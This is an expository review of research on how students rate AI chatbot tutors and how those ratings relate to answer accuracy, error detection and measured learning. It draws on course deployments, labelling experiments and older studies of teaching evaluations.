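Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating AI in College Education*, compared answers in a medical imaging course at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in spring 2024. Students submitted questions after lectures. Staff selected some, obtained answers from a teaching assistant, GPT-4 Turbo or a course chatbot built on it, and asked the class to choose between two answers to each. Students generally preferred structured answers with bullet points. Most of them disliked answers that opened with equations, although some found formulas useful when the answer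 explained them in detail.

After the first two questions, the researchers had GPT-4 turn the students' comments into instructions for a new version of the course chatbot. On seven further questions, students liked its answers about as much as the alternatives, or more. The new version also had more course material to draw on, and the answers differed in author and content, so the improvement may not have come from the layout. Students voted on preference rather than correctness, so the study is better evidence of what they like to read than of what helps them understand.

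Bullet points can make an argument easier or harder to follow. They work well for listing the differences between two scanning methods. But when a chatbot uses them to explain why one method produces a sharper image, it may leave out the words that connect cause and effect, so the answer looks complete without explaining why the image is sharper.

### Who students think wrote the answer

In *Blinded But Biased*, Lambert (2026) reports a pilot at the University of Cincinnati in which seven doctoral nursing students rated statistical advice without knowing who had written it. Each student submitted a question about their own project and received three answers in random order, one each from a statistics professor, a trained graduate assistant and a custom version of ChatGPT. The chatbot had access to lecture slides, tips and earlier replies from more than 15 years of advising such students.

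Students rated the chatbot highest for helpfulness, at 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.57 for the assistant and 2.86 for the professor. The order was the same for satisfaction, but the chatbot and the professor tied on how likely students were to use the answer. All seven students then guessed wrong about which answer had come from the chatbot, with four choosing the professor's and three the assistant's. They had rated the answers they chose lower than the others.

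The university's headline, *Students prefer AI chatbots, until they know it is one*, overstates the evidence, because nobody told the students which answer was the chatbot's. Lambert concludes that students marked an answer down when they suspected a chatbot had written it. But they guessed who wrote an answer after rating it, so they may have disliked the answer first and then assumed a chatbot wrote it. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) cites research in which people tended to credit good feedback to human experts, regardless of who wrote it.

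Another problem with the comparison is that no student picked the chatbot's answer, so all seven of its answers fall into the group that students did not suspect, and their high ratings raise that group's average. We can use the published averages to separate out the chatbot's answers. Each column below covers seven answers.

| Average rating out of 5 | Chatbot's answers | Human answers that students took for the chatbot's | Other human answers |
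|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.43 | 3.00 | 3.43 |
| Satisfaction | 4.43 | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Likelihood of use | 3.29 | 1.86 | 3.86 |

The published gap in helpfulness between suspected and unsuspected answers is 0.93 points, but among the human answers alone it is 0.43. For likelihood of use, the gap among the human answers is 2 points, slightly larger than the published gap for that measure. Students may therefore have been reluctant to use answers they suspected, or they may have suspected answers they had no use for.

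Seven students are too few to settle this. Even if they had guessed at random, there would be a 6% chance that none of them picked the chatbot. The result also depends on one professor and one assistant, whose replies may have been unusually brief or good. Students did not rate correctness, so the pilot can't show whether they preferred the most accurate advice. It does show that students can like a chatbot's answers when they don't know the source, and it gives a reason to test the effect of suspicion properly. Lambert plans a larger study with about 55 students.

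Students' ability to recognise a chatbot's work varies. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students in a writing course identified human and AI feedback correctly every time, but elsewhere in the study, students distinguished a large language model's feedback from a person's only 51% of the time.

Researchers can test the effect of students' beliefs about who is helping them by putting different labels on the same help. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 introductory programming students two tutoring sessions by text chat, one labelled as human and the other as AI. The same human tutor wrote the messages in both. Students gave the "human" somewhat higher median ratings for enjoyment (11 compared with 10 out of 12) and connection (19 compared with 16 out of 24), but neither difference was significant after correction for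 multiple tests. In interviews, 11 students doubted that an AI could really care about them.

The tutor made some mistakes under both labels, and students usually excused them. The label affected how students explained a mistake but did not help them find it. One student did not notice that the "AI" had accepted a wrong answer until the tutor showed sample solutions, and then blamed AI's poor memory. Another forgave the "human" for rejecting a correct answer, saying that "we humans make mistakes".

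*Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) tested source labels on 148 adults who were beginning or near-beginning programmers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback, but the researchers attributed it to either an AI or a human teaching assistant. When the feedback came after the same delay, people who believed a person had written it rated its helpfulness 4.44 out of 5, and people who knew an AI had written it rated it 4.21, which was not a significant difference. Those who believed a person had written it also spent about 28% longer on the task, but this difference was not significant after the planned correction. A label may therefore change how hard people work without changing their ratings much.

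The researchers told 50 people that a teaching assistant had written their feedback, and 23 did not believe it. Those 23 wrote simpler programs than people who had received openly labelled AI feedback after the same delay. The researchers did not control who believed the label, so the sceptical people may simply have put in less effort. Still, the result is a reason for instructors not to present a chatbot's comments as their own.

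In the earlier experiments that Vu and colleagues review, some students trusted feedback more when it was labelled as coming from an AI, and others when it was labelled as coming from a human. A university that compares its chatbot with its tutors should therefore hide the source to compare the answers themselves, and reveal it to learn how students will react in practice.

### Easier to understand or merely easier to believe

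Style helps students when it makes the content easier to follow or check, but it misleads them when it makes an answer more convincing regardless of whether the answer is right.

Suppose a student asks how long a ball takes to fall 20 metres, taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared. A chatbot works out that the square of the time is 4, but doesn't take the square root and answers four seconds instead of two. If each step is on its own line, the student can see "t² = 4" followed by "t = 4" and may notice the mistake. She is less likely to notice it in a smooth paragraph that ends "which gives about four seconds". Opening with "Great question!" would not help her find the mistake, but it might put her in a better mood when she rates the answer.

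The Göttingen physics students' marks could not show whether a style makes an answer clearer or only more persuasive. To find out, researchers would have to present both correct and incorrect answers in two styles. If a warm tone raised acceptance of correct answers from 70% to 80% and of incorrect ones from 50% to 60%, the AUC would stay at 0.60, and the tone would only have made students more trusting. If numbered steps raised acceptance of correct answers from 70% to 80% but lowered acceptance of incorrect ones from 50% to 40%, the AUC would rise to 0.70. None of these experiments on tone, layout or labels made that comparison with students.

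Sources and visible inconsistencies can help people notice errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites research in which these features made people rely less on incorrect answers, while explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect ones. Readers can check a source, but a confident tone helps them judge an answer only if the confidence matches how likely the answer is to be right.

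A confident tone can also make students distrust a chatbot once they see that it is wrong. *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025) describes 14 students who used ChatGPT with Dafny, a programming language whose built-in checker tests whether a program meets its specification. Two distrusted the model because it was overconfident when it was wrong, and two others trusted it because they could check its suggestions with Dafny.

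## Ratings collected from chatbots in real courses

In most of the experiments on tone and labels, the researchers asked every participant for a rating. In an ordinary course, students choose whether to use the chatbot and whether to rate it, and usually nobody checks whether the rated answers were correct.

### Who rates, and how often

*How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,899 students in a compulsory online English course. GPT-4o looked for language errors in their essays, and students could open a list of comments explaining the errors. They could rate each comment thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and if they chose thumbs-down, they could write why.

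Half of the students never opened the comments. The others viewed 19,470 comments and rated about 3% of them, and 92% of these ratings were positive. The ratings came from 259 students, 188 of whom gave only one each. The other 71, fewer than 4% of the class, gave about two-thirds of the ratings, so the 92% mostly reflects their opinions.

Students rate more often when the system asks them at the right moment. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a student's program failed a test, a tutor built on GPT-4 commented on it and the system invited the student to rate the comment. Students rated 38% of the comments in the sample, and in autumn 2025 two-thirds of the sampled students rated at least one. The five options ran from "helpful, all fixed" to "misleading or wrong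 feedback", so a student could call a comment unhelpful without calling it wrong.

In both courses, ratings were only loosely related to quality. Four English teachers gave an average of 4.12 out of 5 to the comments students liked and 3.83 to those they disliked, but the difference was not significant. The teachers' scores differed greatly between versions of the system, averaging about 4.4 for comments written by GPT-4o and 3.1 for comments assembled from templates. The template comments scored lower largely because most of them did not explain what was wrong and why. Students liked 90% of the template comments they rated and 93 to 95% of GPT-4o's. Perhaps they only wanted to know what to change, which nearly every comment included.

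At Berkeley, the odds of a "helpful" rating were about 40% higher when another language model judged that the comment gave correct and relevant guidance. But adding all the measures of quality, along with whether students acted on the comments, improved a statistical model's predictions of the ratings by less than 1%.

### Who is missing

Suppose 1,000 students use a chatbot, and 600 are satisfied with it and 400 are not. If 30% of the satisfied students leave a rating but only 10% of the dissatisfied ones do, the university receives 180 positive ratings and 40 negative ones. That makes 82% of the ratings positive, although only 60% of the students are satisfied. If the two response rates were swapped, only 33% of the ratings would be positive. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not correct either figure.

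Ratings also leave out the views of students who never used the system. In *Autonomous LLM-generated Feedback for Student Exercises in Introductory Software Engineering Courses*, Metzger (2026) describes a tool at the University of Duisburg-Essen that used Gemini 2.5 Flash to comment on exercises. Of 843 active students, 314 used the tool. Only 68, or 8% of the active students, rated its usefulness, giving it an average of 4.1 out of 5. When Metzger asked students why they had not used the tool, 73 answered. About 18% preferred feedback from people, 15% had technical problems and 12% doubted that the tool would help.

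A small reward can persuade less enthusiastic students to respond. In *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026), students earned 1% of their course grade for completing a survey. The 36 who rated the assistant's answers still gave them an average of 4.19 out of 5 for being helpful and informative. High scores therefore don't come only from enthusiasts who volunteer, although some students may have ticked boxes quickly to get the credit.

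The scores may also be high because most answers are good, but high scores still leave little room to show improvement. In a 2023 class described in *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024), 49% of students gave ChatGPT the top mark on a seven-point scale for helpfulness as a programming tutor. Those students could not have rated the much stronger later models any higher.

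Students who think well of a chatbot also tend to think well of the course. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2,019 of 4,898 invited students answered the survey. Students who said the AI learning aids had improved their experience outnumbered those who said the aids had worsened it by 16 to 1. When asked whether they would recommend the class, the first group averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the second 2.96. Good learning aids may have made the class more enjoyable, or students who liked the class may have rated everything in it more favorably. The second explanation has some support, because the aids had no detectable effect on satisfaction in the universities' ordinary course evaluations.

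### Higher grades, higher ratings

*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,527 satisfaction scores collected in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana in 2024/25. Students rated the comments on their graded written answers, not conversations with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each answer to one of eight graders: six language models, a human teaching assistant, or a human assistant whose comments GPT-4o mini had rewritten in ChatGPT's style. Students did not know which grader had marked each answer.

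Students who received higher marks for the answer or the whole assignment tended to be more satisfied with the comments. The researchers do not report how strong this effect was, but they allowed for it when comparing the graders, using a statistical model that predicted each satisfaction score from the grader, the exercise, how generous the student's ratings usually were, the mark for the answer and the total mark for the assignment.

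Without such a correction, a lenient grader would have an advantage. The smallest model, Llama-8B, agreed with the human assistants on only 75% of the marking criteria, compared with 85 to 90% for the other models. On hard questions, it gave about 45% of the answers too many points. Even after the correction, students were not significantly less satisfied with its comments than with the assistants', and its generous marks could have raised its rating further in a plain average.

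Students with low marks may have good reason to be less satisfied with a chatbot. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* reports that in a statistics mock exam at the University of Munich, about 11% of GPT-4's comments on incorrect answers contained an error, compared with 2.6% of its comments on correct ones. The students who most needed an explanation were therefore more likely to get a faulty one. If a university adjusts ratings for grades to remove the effect of students' disappointment with their marks, it may also remove some real differences in the quality of the chatbot's answers.

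### How often deployed systems are wrong

Some teams have checked a course chatbot's answers by hand. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, studied an assistant built on GPT-4 and available to about 2,000 students at three American universities. They read 200 conversations from each of three computer science courses in spring 2024 and judged 92.3% of the responses correct and helpful, 5.5% unhelpful or not closely relevant, and 2.2% wrong.

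The 2.2% error rate is based on only 13 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be between 1.3% and 3.7%. Nearly half of the errors were calculation slips and the rest were conceptual. In one, the assistant misapplied the formula for the average time a computer takes to fetch data from memory. Students in the three courses asked more than 20,000 questions that semester, so at a 2.2% error rate they would have received over 400 wrong answers.

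In the Munich exam, GPT-4 had the lecturers' correct solutions but still made at least one error in 167 of its 2,389 comments, or 7%. The researchers counted as an error anything that might confuse a beginner, including a single wrong word. Two repeated mistakes accounted for 64 of the 167 faulty comments, and 13 of the 38 tasks had no faulty comments.

The lowest figure comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial of Google's LearnLM in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages about mathematics problems, and human tutors approved or changed each one before a pupil saw it. The tutors later found five factual errors, about 0.1% of the drafts. According to Eedi, the learning platform that hosted the trial, most of these came from misreading an image, for example mistaking which option a pupil had selected. But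 the tutors looked for errors only among the 926 drafts they had changed, so the count leaves out any error that a tutor approved by mistake. LearnLM also had an easier task than most chatbots, because its instructions included the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception.

| System | Model and date | Number checked | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science assistant (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-4, spring 2024 | 600 | 2.2% |
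| Statistics mock exam (*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*) | GPT-4, January 2024 | 2,389 | 7.0% |
| Physics Olympiad practice (Maus and colleagues) | GPT-4o, published 2025 | 64 | 20% |
| School mathematics (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*) | LearnLM, May–June 2025 | 926 changed drafts of 3,617 | 0.1% of all drafts |
| English essays (Coyne and colleagues) | GPT-4o, November 2024 version, published 2026 | 286 | 4–8% |

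These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks and the definitions of an error differ. Companies have also released better models since. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered beginners' questions better than the typical educator did, although some answers from language models were still inaccurate. Current models would probably make fewer errors on the tasks in the table, but students may also ask them harder questions.

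Even with a low error rate, most regular users will eventually get a wrong answer. At 2%, a student who asks 100 questions has an 87% chance of getting at least one. *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (Ibitoye and Popoola, 2026) found that 84% of students surveyed in early 2026 had received incorrect or confusing answers. The paper reports that 166 students answered this set of questions, but its percentages fit a group of 31, so the 84% may be less precise than it looks.

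### Why rare errors may be harder to notice

Checking becomes less worthwhile as errors become rarer. If one answer in five is wrong, a student who checks every answer finds an error after five checks on average. At the error rate in the computer science courses, she would need about 46 checks, which would take more than two hours at three minutes each. A sensible student might stop checking, especially after a long run of correct answers.

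No experiment described so far has tested whether students are less likely to notice an error when errors are rare. In the mathematics experiment by Steinbach and colleagues, even the group that received fewer errors had them in half of its feedback. A rare error might stand out more if it contradicts something the student has worked out. But in the Munich exam, 137 of the 167 faulty comments went to students who had answered incorrectly and so were less likely to have a correct solution to compare with the feedback.

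The assistant that Liu and colleagues studied displayed a notice that its responses might be incorrect. They doubt such notices have much effect, because students may lack the time or ability to check every response, but they did not test this.

Students in the English course seem to have reported few of the errors they saw. Teachers judged 4 to 5% of a sample of viewed or rated comments to be factually wrong. If the same was true of all 19,470 viewed comments, students saw about 800 to 1,000 wrong ones. They reported 20 comments as wrong, about 2 to 3% of that number, and some of those 20 may have been correct. Learners in the statistics experiment by Li and colleagues reported about 15% of errors, but they could earn a bonus for doing so. Students in the English course may well have noticed errors without reporting them.

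### How little an average rating changes

Students can also be satisfied with a system while knowing that it makes mistakes. In the Munich exam, each student received about 34 comments, of which two or three were faulty on average, and 93% of surveyed students called the comments useful. That is a reasonable judgment of the comments as a whole, but a single rating of many answers makes it hard to tell a more accurate system from a less accurate one.

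Suppose a university compares system A, which errs in 5% of its answers, with system B, which errs in 10%. Students rate correct answers 4.3 out of 5 and incorrect ones 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1. (The 4.3 and 4.0 are for illustration only. They come from 36 students in the Physics Olympiad study, where the difference was not significant.) The average ratings are then:

- System A: 0.95 × 4.3 + 0.05 × 4.0 = 4.285
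- System B: 0.90 × 4.3 + 0.10 × 4.0 = 4.270

System B makes twice as many errors, but its average is only 0.015 points lower. The number of ratings that the university needs for each system is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a standard deviation of 1 and a difference of 0.015, *n* is about 70,000. The English course produced about 600 ratings, so the university would need more than 100 courses of that size for each system.

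The formula also assumes that the ratings are independent, which they are not if some students are generous with every answer and others are strict. If each student gives ten ratings and the correlation between any two ratings from the same student is 0.3, the university would need 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many ratings, or about 260,000 per system. Having the same students rate both systems could reduce this number, because each student's generosity would then affect both averages.

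A small difference in style would outweigh the difference in accuracy. If students like system B's tone enough to add 0.2 points to every rating, its average rises to 4.47, which is 0.185 points above the more accurate system's average. About 460 ratings per system would be enough to detect that lead. The university could then be confident that students prefer B, and wrongly conclude that B is more accurate.

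Ratings would work better if students recognised errors more reliably. On the cylinder question in Göttingen, students rated the flawed answers almost two points lower for accuracy than the correct one. Experts could also compare the two systems directly by counting errors.

| What the university compares | Difference between A and B | Needed per system |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings, if an error costs 0.3 points | 0.015 points | about 70,000 ratings |
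| Average ratings, if an error costs 2 points | 0.1 points | about 1,600 ratings |
| Share of answers that experts find wrong | 5 percentage points | about 430 answers |

### Problems that ratings reveal

Students are good judges of problems they can see for themselves. *Ethel* (2024) describes a virtual teaching assistant that commented on handwritten homework. Students rated its comments as helpful and correct in three-quarters of cases, but said it had read their handwriting accurately in only about half. They knew what they had written, so they could show the developers where the system was failing. Misread handwriting was also the main reason Ethel tended to underrate solutions.

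Students also notice when a chatbot misunderstands a question. In *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning* (2026), six students compared a chatbot with a teacher. They found the chatbot fast and good at locating documents, but it sometimes struggled with complex or unfamiliar questions.

Surveys can also expose problems with access. Some students at Duisburg-Essen had trouble editing the file format the tool required and asked for a short tutorial. In Munich, 37% of surveyed students found the page for submitting solutions hard to use, possibly because they had to type formulas in LaTeX, a notation new to many of them. Students who can't submit their work get no feedback, whatever the quality of the chatbot's answers.

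Students also complain about how chatbots teach. *An Educator-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent for Scaffolded Feedback in Conceptual Database Design* (2026) describes an assistant that gave hints in stages. Of 28 students who answered the relevant questions, 12 said it was repetitive and 11 said it stayed too indirect when they needed an answer. None said it gave away too much too early. Only about half of the class took the survey, and the researchers warn that those who did may differ from the rest.

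*Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) reports that the share of students' comments praising the AI feedback for usable suggestions or a clear next step fell from 67% on the first homework to 43% on the thirteenth. Some students complained that the feedback was generic or repetitive. The instructions for generating the feedback also changed during the semester, so students' growing familiarity with it may not explain the whole decline.

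Different ratings can also move in opposite directions. In *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant* (2025), students' average rating for helpfulness fell from 3.64 before they used the assistant to 3.54 afterwards, while their trust in its answers rose. The first survey recorded expectations, so students may have found the assistant slightly less helpful but more reliable than they expected.

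Written reports are more useful than scores for finding errors, if someone reads them. In the circuit analysis course described in *WIP*, one student complained that the tutor had rejected an answer identical to the tutor's own solution. The developers filed this complaint under "Other", so their count of students who had reported errors, which was one, did not include this student.

Even if few students report errors, they may catch one that recurs. In the Munich exam, GPT-4 used the wrong table for a question about quartiles and gave 34 students incorrect information. If each of them had a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would have been about 64%. At the 15% that Li and colleagues found, it would have been over 99%. A single report would have been enough for the lecturers to find the mistake and warn the other 33 students.

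## Student ratings compared with measured learning

Students can learn well from a chatbot that makes a few mistakes, and they can learn badly from an accurate one if it does their homework for them. Their ratings might therefore be a good guide to how much they learn even if they are a poor guide to accuracy. To find out, researchers have to compare ratings with scores on a test that students take without help. Much of the evidence comes from comparisons of this kind for lecturers, which researchers had been making for decades before chatbots existed.

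### Active classes and lectures

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same physics to 149 Harvard students. Late in the semester, the researchers randomly split the students in each of two introductory courses between two rooms for two classes. One room had an active class on static equilibrium (the forces on objects that stay still) and then a lecture on fluids. The other had a lecture on static equilibrium and then an active class on fluids. Every student therefore experienced both methods, and each of the two instructors used both.

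In the lectures, the instructor solved example problems while students filled in the answers on a handout. In the active classes, students first tried the same problems in small groups, and the instructor then gave them the same solutions. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test. The person who wrote the tests had not seen the teaching materials.

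Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after the lectures, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures followed a normal distribution, the average student in an active class would outscore about two-thirds of those in a lecture, while the average student in a lecture would report a stronger feeling of learning than about 70% of those in an active class. Students also preferred to have all their physics classes taught like the lecture.

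Because the content was identical and each student tried both methods, differences between students or materials can't easily explain the result. But it is based on only one class of each kind and a test taken minutes later. It also compares the two methods rather than individual students, so within a single class, those who felt they had learned more may still have scored higher.

A similar pattern appears in ordinary courses. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 77% of students in lecture-based courses felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot of group activity. This is only an association, because the courses may have differed in other ways.

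Active teaching can raise ratings as well as learning. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students, using nearly the same survey. In the interactive sessions, teams discussed multiple-choice questions about patients for a minute or two before the instructor explained the answers. In the lectures, the instructor talked through the same questions. Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after the interactive sessions, and this time their feeling of learning was also higher, by 0.56 standard deviations.

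The survey and test results agree for the group as a whole but not for every kind of student. Students in the upper half by first-year grades scored only 0.05 standard deviations higher after the interactive session, which was not a significant improvement, yet they felt they had learned about half a standard deviation more. The lower half gained much more on the test, but their feeling of learning did not rise significantly more than the upper half's. A medical school relying on the survey would have chosen the better method without finding out which students it helped.

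Ratings can also stay the same while learning improves. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) experimentally compared two ways of teaching psychology students. Some took part in an experiment and analysed their own class's data, while others heard about the experiment and analysed existing data. Students taught the active way had more knowledge and confidence but did not give better evaluations. The study had only 39 students, so it could have missed a modest difference in evaluations.

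### Course evaluations and exam results

Universities use end-of-course evaluations to compare teachers. Researchers have tested these evaluations in courses where many teachers teach separate groups of students, called sections, and all students take the same final exam. If students learn more from teachers they rate highly, sections with higher average ratings should also have higher average exam scores. In 1981, Peter Cohen combined 68 such studies and found a correlation of .43 between the two averages, which defenders of evaluations have cited ever since.

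*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) argues that this figure came largely from very small studies. In a study of five sections, a correlation has to reach about .88 to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to be those that happened to find a strong correlation. Two studies from 1953, each with five sections of introductory psychology, found correlations of .89 and −.80. The largest study, with 190 sections, found a correlation of .04.

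Uttl and colleagues collected 97 studies and estimated what the correlation would be without this bias. They also looked separately at studies that controlled for students' earlier knowledge or ability. Such controls matter because students usually choose their own sections. If stronger students choose popular teachers, ratings and exam scores will rise together even if those teachers are no better than others.

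| Studies | Average correlation | After correction for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | .23 | .12 |
| The 34 that allowed for earlier knowledge or ability | .16 | −.06 |

If ratings and exam scores are normally distributed, a correlation of .43 means that the higher-rated of two sections would also have the higher exam average about 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. At a correlation of .23 this falls to about 57%, and at .12 to about 54%.

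According to its abstract, the meta-analysis found no significant correlations, which is a slight overstatement. The corrected estimate for all 97 studies is small but distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from .03 to .21. The estimate for the 34 better-controlled studies, which are more relevant, is not distinguishable from zero.

### How defenders of evaluations reply

Some defenders of student ratings argue that students know things nobody else does. Benton and Ryalls (2016), in *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction*, published shortly before the meta-analysis, point out that students observe their classes on many occasions. They recommend evaluations as one of several sources for judging and improving teaching. This is compatible with a low correlation between ratings and learning, because a student can report accurately that a lecturer arrives late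 or never answers questions even if she can't tell how much she has learned.

Benton and Li (2019), in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, criticise several studies that challenge evaluations, though they do not address the meta-analysis. They object, for example, that one study of gender bias gave no evidence that its final exam was a reliable and valid measure of learning. The same objection could apply to some of the 97 studies. A poor exam would weaken the correlation even if students judged their teachers well, and so would a course in which all the teachers were about equally good. These problems could explain the low correlation, but they aren't evidence that ratings track learning.

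In *Making Sense of Today's Use of Student Evaluations of Teaching (SET)*, a reply to a later article by Uttl, Graf (2024) concedes that evaluations do not predict how much a teacher contributes to learning, but defends them as valid measures of satisfaction. If students dislike a calculus course because it is compulsory, their low rating still accurately reports their experience. Graf therefore thinks universities can use evaluations as coffee shops use customer surveys, although he would prefer standardized tests of what students learn.

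Graf's defence is consistent, but he concedes that if satisfaction is the goal, teachers can reach it by giving higher grades and assigning less work. A developer could presumably do the same by having a chatbot give complete answers.

### Chatbot studies that measured both

Asher, Cao and Carvalho's *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared four kinds of feedback in a randomized experiment with 400 American adults recruited online. The participants were learning to write equations for problems about fences. In one problem, a rancher has $600 to enclose a rectangular pen, and fencing costs $6 a foot on the two sides of length *x* and $2 a foot on the two sides of length *y*. The correct equation is 12*x* + 4*y* = 600. At the start, the researchers excluded anyone who could already solve a simple problem of this kind.

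After each of three practice problems, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also read a general explanation, and a third received an additional explanation of any error they had made, written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the fourth group, the same model acted as a Socratic tutor, asking questions that led learners towards the answer. Participants then rated how helpful the feedback was and how well the instruction had prepared them, and took a test.

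| Feedback | Helpfulness (out of 6) | Felt prepared (out of 6) | Score on practised skills | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 4.18 | 3.80 | 41% | 6.8 |
| General explanation | 4.43 | 3.85 | 48% | 6.8 |
| Explanation of the learner's own error added | 4.77 | 4.14 | 42% | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutor | 5.03 | 4.67 | 54% | 13.3 |

The Socratic tutor came first on all three measures of quality. Its learners scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who read explanations (p = 0.048), and they rated the feedback 0.34 standard deviations more helpful. A developer who chose the highest-rated version would therefore have chosen the one that taught the practised skills best. But the tutor took almost twice as long, and Asher and colleagues did not test whether spending that time on extra practice problems would have taught as much. The groups did not differ significantly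 on test questions that went beyond the practised skills.

Below first place, the ratings were less informative about learning. Learners rated explanations, including the Socratic tutor's, 0.45 standard deviations more helpful than the correct answer alone, but did not score significantly higher with them (p = 0.094). Learners who received an explanation of their own errors rated its helpfulness 4.77, but scored about the same as those who saw only the correct answer. They may have valued the personal attention, or found the explanation clear without being able to apply it to a new problem.

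An individual learner's rating was also only weakly related to what that person had learned. Across all 400 participants, test scores on the practised skills correlated at .26 with ratings of helpfulness and at .31 with feeling prepared. Some of this correlation arises because people who solved more practice problems at the first attempt both scored higher on the test and gave higher ratings. If we use the published correlations to hold first-attempt success constant, both figures fall to about .15.

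Ratings and learning also agreed in the British trial of Google's LearnLM. Pupils who answered a mathematics question incorrectly received a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM supervised by a human. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports how often they then answered correctly.

| Support | Same question, second attempt | First question of the next unit |
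|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Pupils who had tutoring rated its helpfulness 3.9 out of 5, and those who had hints rated them 3.6. Only 27 of the 165 pupils answered the survey, so the researchers put the probability that tutoring really had the higher rating at about 75%. They were more than 99.9% sure that pupils tutored by LearnLM did better on the next unit than pupils given hints. The reported ratings do not separate LearnLM from the human tutors, and the difference in learning between those two groups is uncertain, at 5.5 percentage points with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4.

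Students can lose trust in a chatbot without any visible effect on their performance. *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* reports further results from the 31 graduate students who received verbal reasoning help in several styles. Students who noticed more inconsistency between the replies reported more damage to their trust (a correlation of .62) and a worse effect on their learning (.50). Neither judgment correlated with their number of correct answers.

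The study could have missed a modest link because, with 31 students, a correlation below about .35 would not be significant. The students also had the chatbot's help while answering, so their accuracy measured performance rather than learning. Trust and perceived learning came from the same survey as the reports of inconsistency, so an annoyed student may have answered all the questions more negatively.

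Low accuracy ratings don't show whether students learned, either. The mathematics learners in Steinbach's study recognised that their feedback was often wrong, but some still improved more than learners who received no feedback.

### Why learning can feel like failure

When Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of the physics students, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 described frustration or confusion. Struggling with a problem shows a student what she didn't understand, which she may never find out if she only watches an instructor solve it. *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (2019) develops the misinterpreted-effort hypothesis, under which learners take the effort a method demands as a sign that it isn't working. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) conclude more generally that people's intuitions about how to manage their own learning are unreliable,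 and that everyday experience does not seem to correct them.

Students appear to judge their own learning better when they already know something about the subject. Among the physics students, the feeling of learning matched test scores more closely for those who had known more physics beforehand, although the evidence was only moderately strong. Beginners may rely more on how smoothly a class runs, as students did when they rated fluent lecturers highly without learning more from them.

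Effort does not always lower ratings, however. Learners with the Socratic tutor practised for nearly twice as long as the others, yet found the session less frustrating and less draining than those who read explanations. This may be because they often ended up correcting their mistakes. The tutor led them to a correct equation after 64% of their errors, and those who corrected more of their errors felt better prepared. In the physics interviews, by contrast, 10 of the 17 students had worried that their mistakes in class would go uncorrected. This explanation fits both studies, but neither tested it directly, and learners who corrected more errors may simply have been more able.

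Human tutors made changes to LearnLM's messages, and 44% of these adjusted the pace, often because a pupil was tiring of questions. Without those changes, pupils might have rated the tutoring lower.

### Why a finished answer feels like understanding

Students who are given a complete solution don't have to struggle with the problem, and often don't learn how to solve it. For example, a student who reads that the equation for a rancher's fence is 12*x* + 4*y* = 600 can check that two sides at $6 a foot cost 12*x* and two at $2 a foot cost 4*y*. Each step makes sense, so the problem seems easy. But on a test she has to work out which terms the equation needs, and following the solution gave her no practice in that.

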